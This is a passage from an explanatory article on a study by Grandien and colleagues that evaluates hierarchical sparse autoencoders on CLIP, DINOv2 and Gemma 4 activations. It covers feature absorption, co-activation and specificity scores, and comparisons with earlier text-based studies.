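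Another of their figures supports this explanation. They averaged the vectors of each feature's 20 strongest images and compared the averages between features. On CLIP, the typical similarity was 0.85 for H-SAE, compared with 0.58 to 0.65 for the other designs. Two random images have a similarity of about 0.4 in CLIP, so the averages of two random sets of 20 images would have a similarity of about

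$$\frac{0.4}{\tfrac{1}{20}+\tfrac{19}{20}\times0.4}=0.93$$

if every image counted equally. On DINOv2, where two random images have a similarity of about 0.01, the same calculation gives 0.17. The figure was 0.13 for H-SAE and at most 0.03 for the others. Since 94% of the H-SAE's features are children, many of them must respond to images that are not much more alike than a random selection.

### An empty graph

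On CLIP, matching pursuit had by far the best reconstruction but produced no hierarchy. On Gemma 4, it produced a single family of features in two of three training runs and none in the other. Grandien and colleagues point out that the graph method requires similar features to be active together, which matching pursuit discourages by subtracting each feature it chooses.

That may be unfair to matching pursuit, but it doesn't rule out every hierarchy. If the dictionary had a "dog" feature and a perpendicular feature for what distinguishes corgis, both would be active on a corgi and the link between them would pass. The empty graph suggests that few pairs in the trained dictionary were related this way.

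Linking features by masked cosine similarity instead produced a graph of about 500 features for matching pursuit on CLIP. On average, the parent was active on only 12% of the inputs that activated the child, and just 3% of children were more specific than their parents. When both were active, the parent was at least as strong as the child 94% of the time, but this dominance is meaningful only if the first two requirements are also met.

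### Soft absorption

Version B of "tennis" is what Grandien and colleagues call soft absorption. The parent and child are both active, but the parent tends to be weaker when the child is stronger. In the familiar, hard form, the parent is inactive.

The proof by Chanin and colleagues suggests how soft absorption could arise. On the path from a faithful dictionary to an absorbed one, the parent's encoder direction is $\mathbf{f}_1-\delta\mathbf{f}_2$. If the true strengths of parent and child are $z_p$ and $z_c$, the parent feature's strength is

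$$z_p-\delta z_c$$

as long as this is above zero. With $z_p=3$ and $\delta=0.5$, raising $z_c$ from 1 to 4 lowers the parent feature from 2.5 to 1. At $z_c=6$ it reaches zero, and soft absorption has become hard. The partial absorption in Chanin and colleagues' artificial data is the same effect on a single input.

Every SAE with a graph showed a positive correlation on average, but each also had many families where it was negative. H-SAE had such families too, because nothing in its design stops a parent's encoder from subtracting some of a child's direction.

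Soft absorption harms detection less than a silent parent. It matters more when a feature's strength is used to measure how much of a concept is present. A "dog" feature with soft absorption would activate most weakly on the most typical corgis, and switching it off would remove less of the dog direction from them than from other dogs.

But a low score does not always mean absorption. In Costa and colleagues' artificial tree, where the strengths of parents and children were independent, even a perfect dictionary would score about 0 for correlation and 0.5 for dominance. If the vectors all have the same length, a larger child component leaves less room for the parent's, which can make the correlation negative without any fault in the SAE.

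Grandien and colleagues treat strength as evidence, so a clear view of a tennis racket should also be strong evidence of tennis. This is reasonable for a detector but less obviously so for an SAE, where strength sets how much of each direction to add. Separating soft absorption from a real pattern in the data would require knowing the parent's true strength on each image, as Chanin and colleagues did for their artificial data.

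Grandien and colleagues suggest relaxing the strict limits on how many features can be active. They think a less sparse SAE whose features behave consistently could be more useful than a sparser one without meaningful structure.

### Birds, angels and billiards

In one of the better families from CLIP, a "birds" feature has various kinds of bird below it, and "chickens" branches further into hens, roosters and eggs. Angels also appear under "birds", probably because of their wings. In another family, "pool" has swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards as children. CLIP learned from captions, and people use the word "pool" for both billiards and swimming pools, even though they look nothing alike.

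The scores can't reveal this kind of mistake because they use the same encoder to measure image similarity. If CLIP places billiard tables near swimming pools, the two features count as good siblings. Grandien and colleagues therefore recommend that people also inspect the graphs.

The researchers tested their measure of specificity, the monosemanticity score, on the ImageNet taxonomy, treating category membership as a feature that is either on or off. The child category scored higher than its parent in 94% of links, so the measure works for clean categories, where the parent includes all the child's images and adds more varied ones. The measure doesn't solve the problem of noisy features, which look general but may represent nothing.

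CLIP and DINOv2 provided one vector for each whole image, so things that often appear together, such as cows and fields, can be mistaken for parent and child concepts, a problem Wittenmayer and colleagues had avoided. In one failed family, the parent responded to birds flying against open sky, and its children responded to the moon, plants and birds, which often appear in the same pictures but are not more specific versions of one another.

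Feature selection also affects the comparison. The flat SAE's graph contains only the third of its features that passed the filters, whereas H-SAE's graph contains all of its features, including any that are noisy or hardly active. Removing parents with too many children mainly helped the flat SAE. Without that step, its graph was larger, but its features were less coherent and its parents were less often active with their children. H-SAE might look better if its links had to pass the same filters.

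The ranking of the other designs is more reliable. The main trends were similar across encoders and persisted in graphs built with masked cosine similarity, although co-activation was worse overall.

### From images to text

The results for H-SAE seem to conflict with those of Muchane and colleagues, who found families such as marriage and airports in Gemma 2's activations on text. But the two H-SAEs differed in more than their data. Grandien and colleagues' version had 361 parents, of which 32 were active on each image, so the average parent was active on 9% of all images and had to represent a broad concept. An H-SAE with 16,384 parents, 32 of them active on each input, would use each parent on only 0.2% of inputs on average, so a parent could represent a concept as narrow as marriage.

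The amount of training data also differed. The image collection, CC3M, has about three million captioned pictures, and a million of them were used to build and score the graphs. That left roughly two million vectors for training the H-SAE, although each one was used 100 times. Muchane and colleagues used a billion vectors. Either difference could have made the children harder to learn.

The six designs in the comparison also didn't include two kinds of hierarchical SAE, HSAE and Tree SAE. Luo and colleagues reported meaningful hierarchies from HSAE in several language models. The Gemma 4 activations came from image patches, so those results don't show how the designs would perform on words.

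In the text studies, neither Muchane and colleagues nor Luo and colleagues measured how often a child was more specific than its parent. An H-SAE trained on text could therefore have some readable families and little absorption, yet many of its children could be as incoherent as those found on images.

Grandien and colleagues propose applying their requirements to other kinds of data. The co-activation scores would work on text unchanged. Measuring specificity and sibling similarity would require a new way to compare inputs, because an SAE on a language model describes one token at a time, and the same token can mean different things in different sentences.
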